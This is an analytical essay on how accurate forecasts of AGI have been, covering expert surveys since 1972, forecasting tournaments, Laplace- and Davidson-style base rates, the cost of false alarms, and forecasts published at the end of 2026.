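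If the government prepares because of a public warning, there is a 90 per cent chance that the loss never comes and people remember a false alarm. Later a second threat appears, with a 50 per cent chance of a loss of 100. Preparation again costs 1 and removes a fifth of the loss, so it saves an expected 10, for a net gain of 9. If the false alarm makes the government 20 percentage points less likely to prepare, that expected gain falls by 1.8. Since the chance of a false alarm is 90 per cent, the expected loss from it is 1.62. This exceeds the net gain of 1 from preparing for the first threat, so the first warning does more harm than good.

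| Case | Expected benefit of preparing | Cost of preparing | Expected cost of a false alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on later warnings | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Later threat equally likely; government ignores the warning completely | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Later threat has a 50 per cent chance; government is 20 points less likely to prepare | 2 | 1 | 1.62 | −0.62 |

In the last case, the answer reverses if the false alarm makes the government more than about 12 percentage points less likely to prepare. In the middle case, it never reverses, because preparing for the later threat would gain only 1 on net. People who worry about false alarms therefore need to believe that better-founded warnings, or many more of them, will come later.

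The example leaves out the opposite mistake, in which experts stay silent and a disaster follows. People may then trust them less than after a false alarm. A false alarm damages trust because of the warning, not the preparation, so a government can reduce the damage by preparing without announcing a date for AGI.

Careful wording only partly solves the problem. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster is not wrong just because no disaster happens, but many listeners will remember only the alarm. Sempere makes a similar point about a world with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a great pandemic or other catastrophe. Until the catastrophe comes, forecasters who correctly say 2 per cent will have a worse record than those who say zero, and there is about a two-in-three chance that it will not come within 20 years.

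### Warnings that people discounted

Trump gave the clearest recent example in his speech at the United Nations, when he said that the people who now warn that AI will kill everyone had earlier said global warming would do so within 12 years. Borenstein (2026) of the Associated Press corrected him in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The 2018 UN report said that the world was 12 years from passing 1.5 degrees of long-term warming, not that everyone would die, and studies now project that the world will pass that limit within a few years.

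Trump was therefore dismissing one warning because of a failed prediction that the report had never made. His dismissal is weak evidence that false alarms change policy, because he had opposed strict AI rules since January 2025. David Sacks's remarks about GPT-5 are also weak evidence.

The "Y2K" problem, in which older computers could misread dates after 1999, is another possible case. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* says predictions of a "computer-induced apocalypse" made a repairable fault look beyond human control. But people did a lot of work to repair it, so the lack of a disaster does not prove the warnings were wrong. The article gives no example of officials ignoring a later warning because of Y2K.

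There is a closer parallel in the history of AI, though it concerns a promise. Reviewing machine translation for the ALPAC committee may have made John Pierce more sceptical of DARPA's speech programme, but DARPA funded it anyway.

None of these cases shows that an earlier failure changed a government's decision. Sinha counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety every year since 2023, which is enough for people to start ignoring them. But Sinha also writes that safety concerns dominated the debate in September 2026, so there was no obvious sign of fatigue by then.

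### Measures that do not depend on AGI

A measure is worth taking regardless of when AGI arrives if its benefits without AGI cover its cost. In the example, preparation that also prevented 1 unit of ordinary harm would be worthwhile even if the chance of AGI were zero. Officials could justify it by citing present harms, so they would not risk raising a false alarm about AGI.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of such measures with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Their article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, recommends independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and preventing current AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Both sides also want governments to watch for a company whose AI is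 rapidly improving itself in secret. The table compares some of these measures with others that depend more on how close AGI is. The entry on a pause is a judgement based on the same reasoning.

| Measure | If AGI is near | If AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Help outsiders notice dangerous systems early | Expose faults in current products |
| Technical experts in government | Can assess dangerous models | Can assess the AI that agencies already use |
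| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Limits damage by AI agents | Limits damage by human hackers |
| Competition and openly available models | May make a superintelligence harder to control | Spread the benefits and reduce dependence on a few companies |
| Licences for building powerful models | May buy time | Give a few companies more power |
| A pause in training the largest models | Gives safety researchers time | Delays useful products for little gain |

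The measures in the first three rows are easy to defend but sometimes hard to carry out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Washington had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides support. They explained that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide funding, whereas a president can restrict AI companies by order.

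Alarm about AGI may help overcome policy inertia. California's SB 53 probably owes its present form to such alarm, but its rules on disclosure and incident reporting would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

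## How accurate forecasts of AGI and of AI progress have been

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and everyone who expected it by a date that has now passed was wrong. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular test a year later, have a much better record. Forecasters who got these wrong had often expected too little progress.

### The 1972 poll

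The oldest known expert survey on human-level AI dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". By the figures Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 per cent expected one within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later still. (Rounding brings the total to 101.)

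The 20-year forecasts failed in 1992 and the 50-year forecasts in 2022, so about 59 per cent of those who answered were too optimistic. The other 42 per cent have not been proved wrong, but their answer, "more than 50 years", was a safe one because it covers every date from 2023 onwards.

The poll is hard to score more precisely than this. Respondents apparently had only five options, and *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that someone who expected a wait of 35 years may therefore have chosen 50. Nobody seems to have asked respondents how confident they were. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that he could only record opinions.

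Still, the computer scientists in this poll were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky had been. Their median answer was 50 years, while most surveys between then and 2015 gave 30 to 40. The poll is evidence against the common belief that AI researchers have always said AGI was 20 years away.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. Most forecasts from the intervening years come from people who volunteered a date in a book, article or interview. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a collection of such statements, which two researchers had compiled from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The collection contained 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave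 a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or a survey's median answer. This method can distort what people meant. AI Impacts, a research group that later cleaned the data, points out in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" mean nearly the same thing, but Armstrong's method could place them 50 years apart.

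The predicted dates for AGI were often 50 years apart, but 34 of the 95 were between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work sound important, while nobody can check the forecast until late in the forecaster's career.

The clustering fits that explanation, but forecasters with consistent beliefs could also produce it. Someone who believes that AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and learns nothing that changes this belief, will say every year that AI is as likely as not to arrive within 20 years.

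Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between forecasters' ages and how far away they predicted AI to be.

By 2012, 15 of the forecasts had failed. Their waiting times had much the same spread as those of the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the failed group contains only forecasts whose dates had already passed. A forecast made in 1990 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, however bad its reasoning.

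Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date. One option in that column, "expert authority", covered experts who gave no reasons, but also other people who relied on experts. The supposed experts therefore included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who wrote about Shakey, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert. Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

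Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The table gives his percentages, together with AI Impacts' median dates for forecasts made since 2000.

| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
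| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

AGI researchers seem to have expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. Their median date was 18 years earlier, although each median is based on between six and 16 people. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, but people who already believe that AGI is close also have more reason to work on it.

### Who is missing from the collection

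AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that were not about general AI, and added some that the search had missed. This produced the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser studied, which he sorted by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, but that would bring the total to 75. The right number is probably 19, which also fits his statement that the first three groups make up about 70 per cent of the forecasts.

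Muehlhauser suspects bias partly because of who ran the search. MIRI commissioned it and had also created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was among the futurists. Searchers who knew the machine learning community better might have found quite different forecasts. The 18 futurists had also spent years discussing the subject with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 18 people who had never met.

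People who volunteer a date also tend to give an earlier one than people who answer only when asked. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, by up to 23 years, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts estimates the overall difference at about a decade, as one would expect if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them.

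Muehlhauser suspects that the early record has the same bias, because most of the first publications on AI gave no date. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He also expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Shannon was right on both counts, but a collection of dated forecasts of human-level AI would leave his out.

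### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys partly solve this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 352 replies, or 21 per cent. In the summer of 2022 she asked the same questions again and got about 740 replies, or 17 per cent, according to Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Only 45 of those people had also answered in 2016. About four in five of the people she contacted for these two surveys did not reply, and they may have had different views from those who did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on a third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023.

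In 2016 Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that could do "every task", would arrive, and the median answer was 2061. The other was when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2138.

The forecasts for tasks and occupations are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later.

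Alexander's explanation is that most of the researchers had never thought hard about the question. They worked on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and had to make up an answer on the spot, so a small change of wording could change it a lot. Asking about occupations probably also led to later forecasts. The question about all occupations came at the end of a list of specific ones, so respondents had just been thinking about real jobs and may have remembered how many awkward duties each involves. "Every task" is too abstract to bring such difficulties to mind. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would replace the last workers, although the question was only about what machines could do.

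The survey also had smaller inconsistencies. When Grace asked what year AI would have a 50 per cent chance of managing a certain kind of image recognition, the typical answer was 2020, but when she asked how likely this was by 2026, the typical answer was still 50 per cent.

### Milestones: 2016 against 2022

Nobody can check the forecast dates for HLMI yet, but Grace also asked about 32 narrower milestones. In 2023, Alexander judged which of them AI had reached. The table shows the median forecast dates for some of these milestones.

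| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Yes, in 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Yes, in 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, in 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite right answer | 2026 | 2032 | Yes, in 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
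| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | No |

Researchers forecast well in 2016. By Alexander's count, they expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range they had given a 90 per cent chance. The researchers who made forecasts in 2022 did much worse. AI reached nine milestones earlier than they expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90 per cent range.

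The score of nine to nil is partly a result of grading so soon. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 none of the median forecasts could yet have proved too optimistic. But other evidence against the 2022 respondents does not depend on when Alexander graded them. They gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as winning at poker. Some may have assumed they had misunderstood the question, since it is odd to be asked to predict the past. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

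Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a date. The typical forecast would have stayed the same between the two surveys if respondents had kept to their original dates, and moved six years later if they had kept to the same number of years. The median change was three years. Researchers who habitually said "about six years" for a fairly hard problem would have looked like excellent forecasters in 2016 and terrible ones in 2022, without having become any worse at forecasting.

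They were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted order and the actual one. Mathematics was one of the biggest surprises. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest, by 2051, but in 2022 they changed that estimate to 2027.

### Forecasts of test scores

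Most AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, but users of the website Metaculus make forecasts regularly and receive a score for each one. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes and 111 questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

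Each forecast gave a range of possible results and how likely each was. Prieto checked where the true result fell within the range. If forecasters have no bias, the results should fall in the upper half about as often as in the lower half. They did across all the questions combined, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

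The forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were only slightly better than chance. On Metaculus's scale, someone who treats every result in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, though its questions may have been harder than usual. Prieto found no sign that forecasts made two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

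A later group predicted benchmark results more accurately. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted several results for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. They were mostly young professionals with some experience of AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a review of their forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

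| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

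These forecasts are impressive, though less so than the starting scores make them seem. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent and the SWE-bench score to 71.7 per cent, and at least some forecasters took this into account. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and excludes the newest models, so the forecasters may have been too cautious there.

The forecasters' worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some did not extend the existing trend, while others reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. The rise in FrontierMath scores also makes the 2016 survey's forecast dates for mathematics look much too late.

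### Forecasts of money, danger and public concern

The same 421 people were much less accurate about AI outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion.

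The forecasters overestimated public concern. The median forecaster thought that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. A few had predicted more than 5 per cent, in some cases because they expected AI to disrupt the job market or make people worry about safety.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Answering 50 per cent each time would have been very slightly more accurate than these medians, as measured by the commonly used Brier score. Three questions are too few to show much, and OpenAI decided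 the ratings. The biggest error was about weapons. Many forecasters doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, but a model could also earn the higher rating by giving enough help to people with basic training.

In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts about the economy, such as the share prices of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could easily explain the difference. Prieto also doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. For example, one question concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists use mainly for simulations. Even if the forecasts of growth in computing power were wrong, the forecasters may not have been wrong about AI.

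### Too fast, too slow or too early to tell

In the table below, "too fast" means that people expected more progress, growth or concern than there was.

| Subject | Usual error | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, dates now past | Too fast | Only forecasts with early dates have come due |
| General intelligence, later dates | Cannot be scored yet | Answers depend heavily on wording |
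| Narrow milestones | Mixed in 2016, too slow in 2022 | Alexander graded the second survey after only a year |
| Benchmark scores | Too slow or about right; too fast on SWE-bench | Companies train their models to do well on some tests |
| AI companies' revenue | Too slow | One year and three companies |
| Research papers and computing power | Too fast | Loosely connected with progress in AI |
| Public concern | Too fast | One survey question |

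The first row needs the most care because, as long as AGI has not arrived, a forecast of it can be proved wrong only if it predicted too early a date. People who have said since the 1970s that AGI was centuries away may turn out to have made a larger error than Simon, but nobody can measure that error yet.

In the 2025 results, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. The results therefore do not show that people who forecast benchmarks well can also be trusted about AGI.

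Forecasters can agree about test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. They differ crucially on how close good benchmark results bring AI to doing every human job. RE-Bench's problems, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

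## What failed predictions imply for present timelines

Many people argue that experts were wrong when they said AGI was near in the past, so the people who say it now are probably wrong too. Muehlhauser studied the early forecasts partly to find out how strong this argument is.

Simon, Good and Minsky said AGI was near, though many of their colleagues were more cautious. Every AGI forecast whose date has passed was wrong.

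Early failures, such as the mistaken 1957 prediction about chess programs, are not much evidence about many current timelines, because the forecasters reasoned differently. Simon and his colleagues reasoned from programs that solved small, tidy problems. Many current forecasters instead extend measured trends, such as how much AI speeds up programming, although these trends can also mislead.

The incentives behind such forecasts have changed less. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Simon and Newell defended their forecasts in much the same way in 1958.

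Platt's law, which Alexander credits to Charles Platt, is a more pointed version of the argument. It says that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If they still did, their forecasts would tell us nothing about AI, but recent forecasts have changed. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three. News outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures, but he has clearly shortened his estimate by more than the time that has passed. He is therefore not just repeating a comfortable number, though he may be caught up in the industry's excitement.

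### What a false alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here the evidence is an alarm, meaning an announcement by prominent experts that AGI is near. The new odds that AGI is near equal the old odds multiplied by the chance of hearing the alarm if AGI is near and divided by the chance of hearing it if AGI is not near.

Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 12 per cent before hearing from any expert. Suppose also that experts would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if AGI were that close, but only 5 per cent of the time if it were not. The alarm is 18 times as likely in the first case, so hearing it multiplies the initial odds of 12 to 88 by 18 and raises the chance of AGI within ten years to 71 per cent.

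Now suppose the experts have a long record of false alarms and would sound the alarm 60 per cent of the time even if AGI were far off. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the alarm raises the chance only to 17 per cent. If they would sound it 90 per cent of the time whether AGI were near or far off, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 12 per cent.

The experts' bad record therefore makes their warnings weak evidence that AGI is near, but it does not push the chance below 12 per cent. That would happen only if experts said AGI was near more often when it was far away than when it was close. A listener who trusted the experts and then learns about their record should lower the estimate towards 12 per cent, but not below it.

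The failures of the 1960s also showed how hard the problem was, because researchers learned that methods that worked on small problems broke down on large ones. But a starting figure of 12 per cent, if it is based on the number of years without AGI, already accounts for the failure to build it. Lowering the figure again because the forecasts for those years were wrong would count the same years twice.

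### A base rate from 70 years without AGI

The 12 per cent comes from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. At the start, every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). AI research began in 1956, so by 2026 there have been 70 failures, and the chance of another in the following year is 71/72.

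The chance of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, leaving 71/81, or 88 per cent. The chance of AGI within ten years is the remaining 10/81, or about 12 per cent. In general, after *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

The calculation is simple, but it starts from an implausibly high probability. Applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within one year and 91 per cent within ten, a more optimistic forecast than even Simon's.

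Davidson solves this by basing the first year's chance on comparable projects. He favours values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. If the first year's chance is 1 in *N* and his other usual settings stay the same, the chance of success in the next *k* years is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table applies this formula to the ten years after 2026.

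| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 90.9% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The 70 years of failure matter much less in the lower rows. A yearly chance that starts at 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little when it does not arrive in decades. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then below about 5 per cent must have assumed from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

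The estimate also depends on the starting date. Laplace's rule gives a 27 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten years if the count begins in 2000, about when Davidson thinks computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort because far more people work on AI now than in 1956, with far more computing power. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. In a hypothetical case where computing power used to double every two years but now doubles twice a year, counting each doubling as a trial would give 20 trials in the next decade, compared with five in an earlier one.

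The table shows Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns correspond to first-year chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. He converted these chances to suit each kind of trial.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
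| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's weighted average for the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, and other settings he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent. He set the weights by intuition and described all his arguments about the chance of success in the first year of research as fairly weak.

The method also excludes, by design, any measure of how capable AI systems are. Davidson warned that this made its near-term figures too high, since the best systems of 2021 were far from AGI. After five more years of progress, the same omission may make them too low.

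A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a LessWrong guide to the method, commented that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense and called the approach "useless". The objection is fair if one takes the model literally, because nobody can point to such a trial. But assuming a first-year chance of 1 in 300 amounts to assuming that AGI was as likely as not to take more than about 300 years. People can reasonably disagree about that number, and the method shows how much the forecast depends on it.

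### Which past cases to count

Davidson's range is wide partly because forecasters can choose different reference classes, the sets of past cases from which they take a base rate.

| Reference class | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions about AI | Errors in both directions | Mixes chess, revenue and AGI |
| Predictions of AGI only | Every date that has passed was too early | Cannot yet include forecasts that were too late |
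| Ambitious goals of a scientific field | Success often takes many decades | Easy to remember the successes and forget the rest |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Very few in any century | Few cases, and people disagree about which belong |
| Extensions of recent AI trends | Fast progress for at least a few more years | Trends can end, or measure the wrong thing |

Davidson lists 11 scientific achievements that took a median of 75 years. With that median, the chance of success in the first year is about 1 in 76. After 70 years of AI research without AGI, the formula gives only a 6 per cent chance of reaching it in the next ten years. Although 70 years is close to the median, the chance is low because each failed year makes it more likely that AGI is one of the slow cases. The list includes only achievements, so it also leaves out goals that scientists have pursued for decades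 without success.

The 1980s boom is a poor example of a failed AGI prediction, because its companies mainly promised programs that matched specialists on narrow tasks. Treating it as one blames today's forecasters for a claim that hardly anyone made. The boom fits better among investment booms, as evidence about whether customers will keep paying.

People who extended trends have done well recently. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend. But 18 months is a short test, and someone who had trusted the faster trend without good reason would have scored just as well.

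A record of correct predictions can mislead in the same way as a record of failed ones. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews explains why he dismissed warnings about AI as a journalist in 2015. He thought that if AI were about to become so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock, and neither was happening. He now thinks those institutions were bad at prediction, and he has decided to put much more trust in the people who warned early.

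This is the argument from history in reverse. Matthews, who now works for the foundation that published Davidson's report, chose a group after learning that it was right about AI's importance. That does not show that the group is right about dates. He acknowledges that similar speculation by the Extropians, a group of futurists, went badly wrong.

### What Dreyfus got right

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the American research institute RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the symbolic AI programs of the time lacked abilities people depend on, such as using context and coping with ambiguity. He could not rely much on failed forecasts, since few had reached their target dates.

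Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report unconvincing, but decided that its criticisms were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", which sounds like a claim about all machines, but he made clear elsewhere that he meant computers programmed with symbolic methods. Few AI researchers replied, and those who did often misrepresented him.

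Dreyfus also cited Claude Shannon, who noted in 1961 that computers did one small operation at a time, while the brain seemed to do many at once and could survive the loss of many parts. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component had a simple, easily described job. Neural networks, which later did well at both tasks, fit this description.

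A book by the librarian Mortimer Taube, also from 1961, made a weaker sceptical case. Taube argued that machine intelligence would conflict with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove. Muehlhauser answers that brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. Taube's objection applied to every possible machine, so it did not help predict which research would fail. Researchers could overcome Dreyfus's objection by changing the particular methods he criticised.

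Some present objections are as specific as Dreyfus's. Hassabis expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, but in April 2026 he identified continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. Current models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge with new information, they lose track of information during long tasks, and they still make basic logical mistakes.

Another barrier is that AI does best where its work is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the length of task that AI completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. For software tasks that are easy to check, this length is about 20 times what it is on the tests of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is a half to a third of the length on METR's tests,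 which implies a gap of 40 to 60 times between easily checked tasks and ordinary ones. If these estimates are even roughly right, some of the most impressive results are weak evidence of how soon AI could replace researchers.

Sceptical arguments can also be testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's forecast more precise, explains why it will probably fail, and describes the intermediate progress it would require, so readers can check each stage.

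A more common but much vaguer objection is that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online, and 52.4 per cent said this, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Unless these researchers specify the breakthrough, nobody can tell whether it has happened. In the same poll, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed.

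Recent results have made some objections outdated, especially in mathematics. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. But in September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed several independent technical checks, but that the institute that awards the prize has not accepted it. It also reports that many other recent results still await independent checking.

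If these proofs hold up, AI can do original mathematics. The objection about tasks that are hard to check would remain, because software can verify a formal proof line by line.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Three groups publish regular forecasts of AGI or something close to it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their latest answers. The AI Futures Project last revised its dates on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus continuously combines its users' forecasts, and the figures below are from 26 October.

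| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
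| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test and the SAT, interprets ambiguous sentences and plays a video game | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a Turing test and programming interviews, answers expert questions on any subject and assembles a Lego set | Median November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
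| AI Futures Project, "top-expert-dominating AI" | AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

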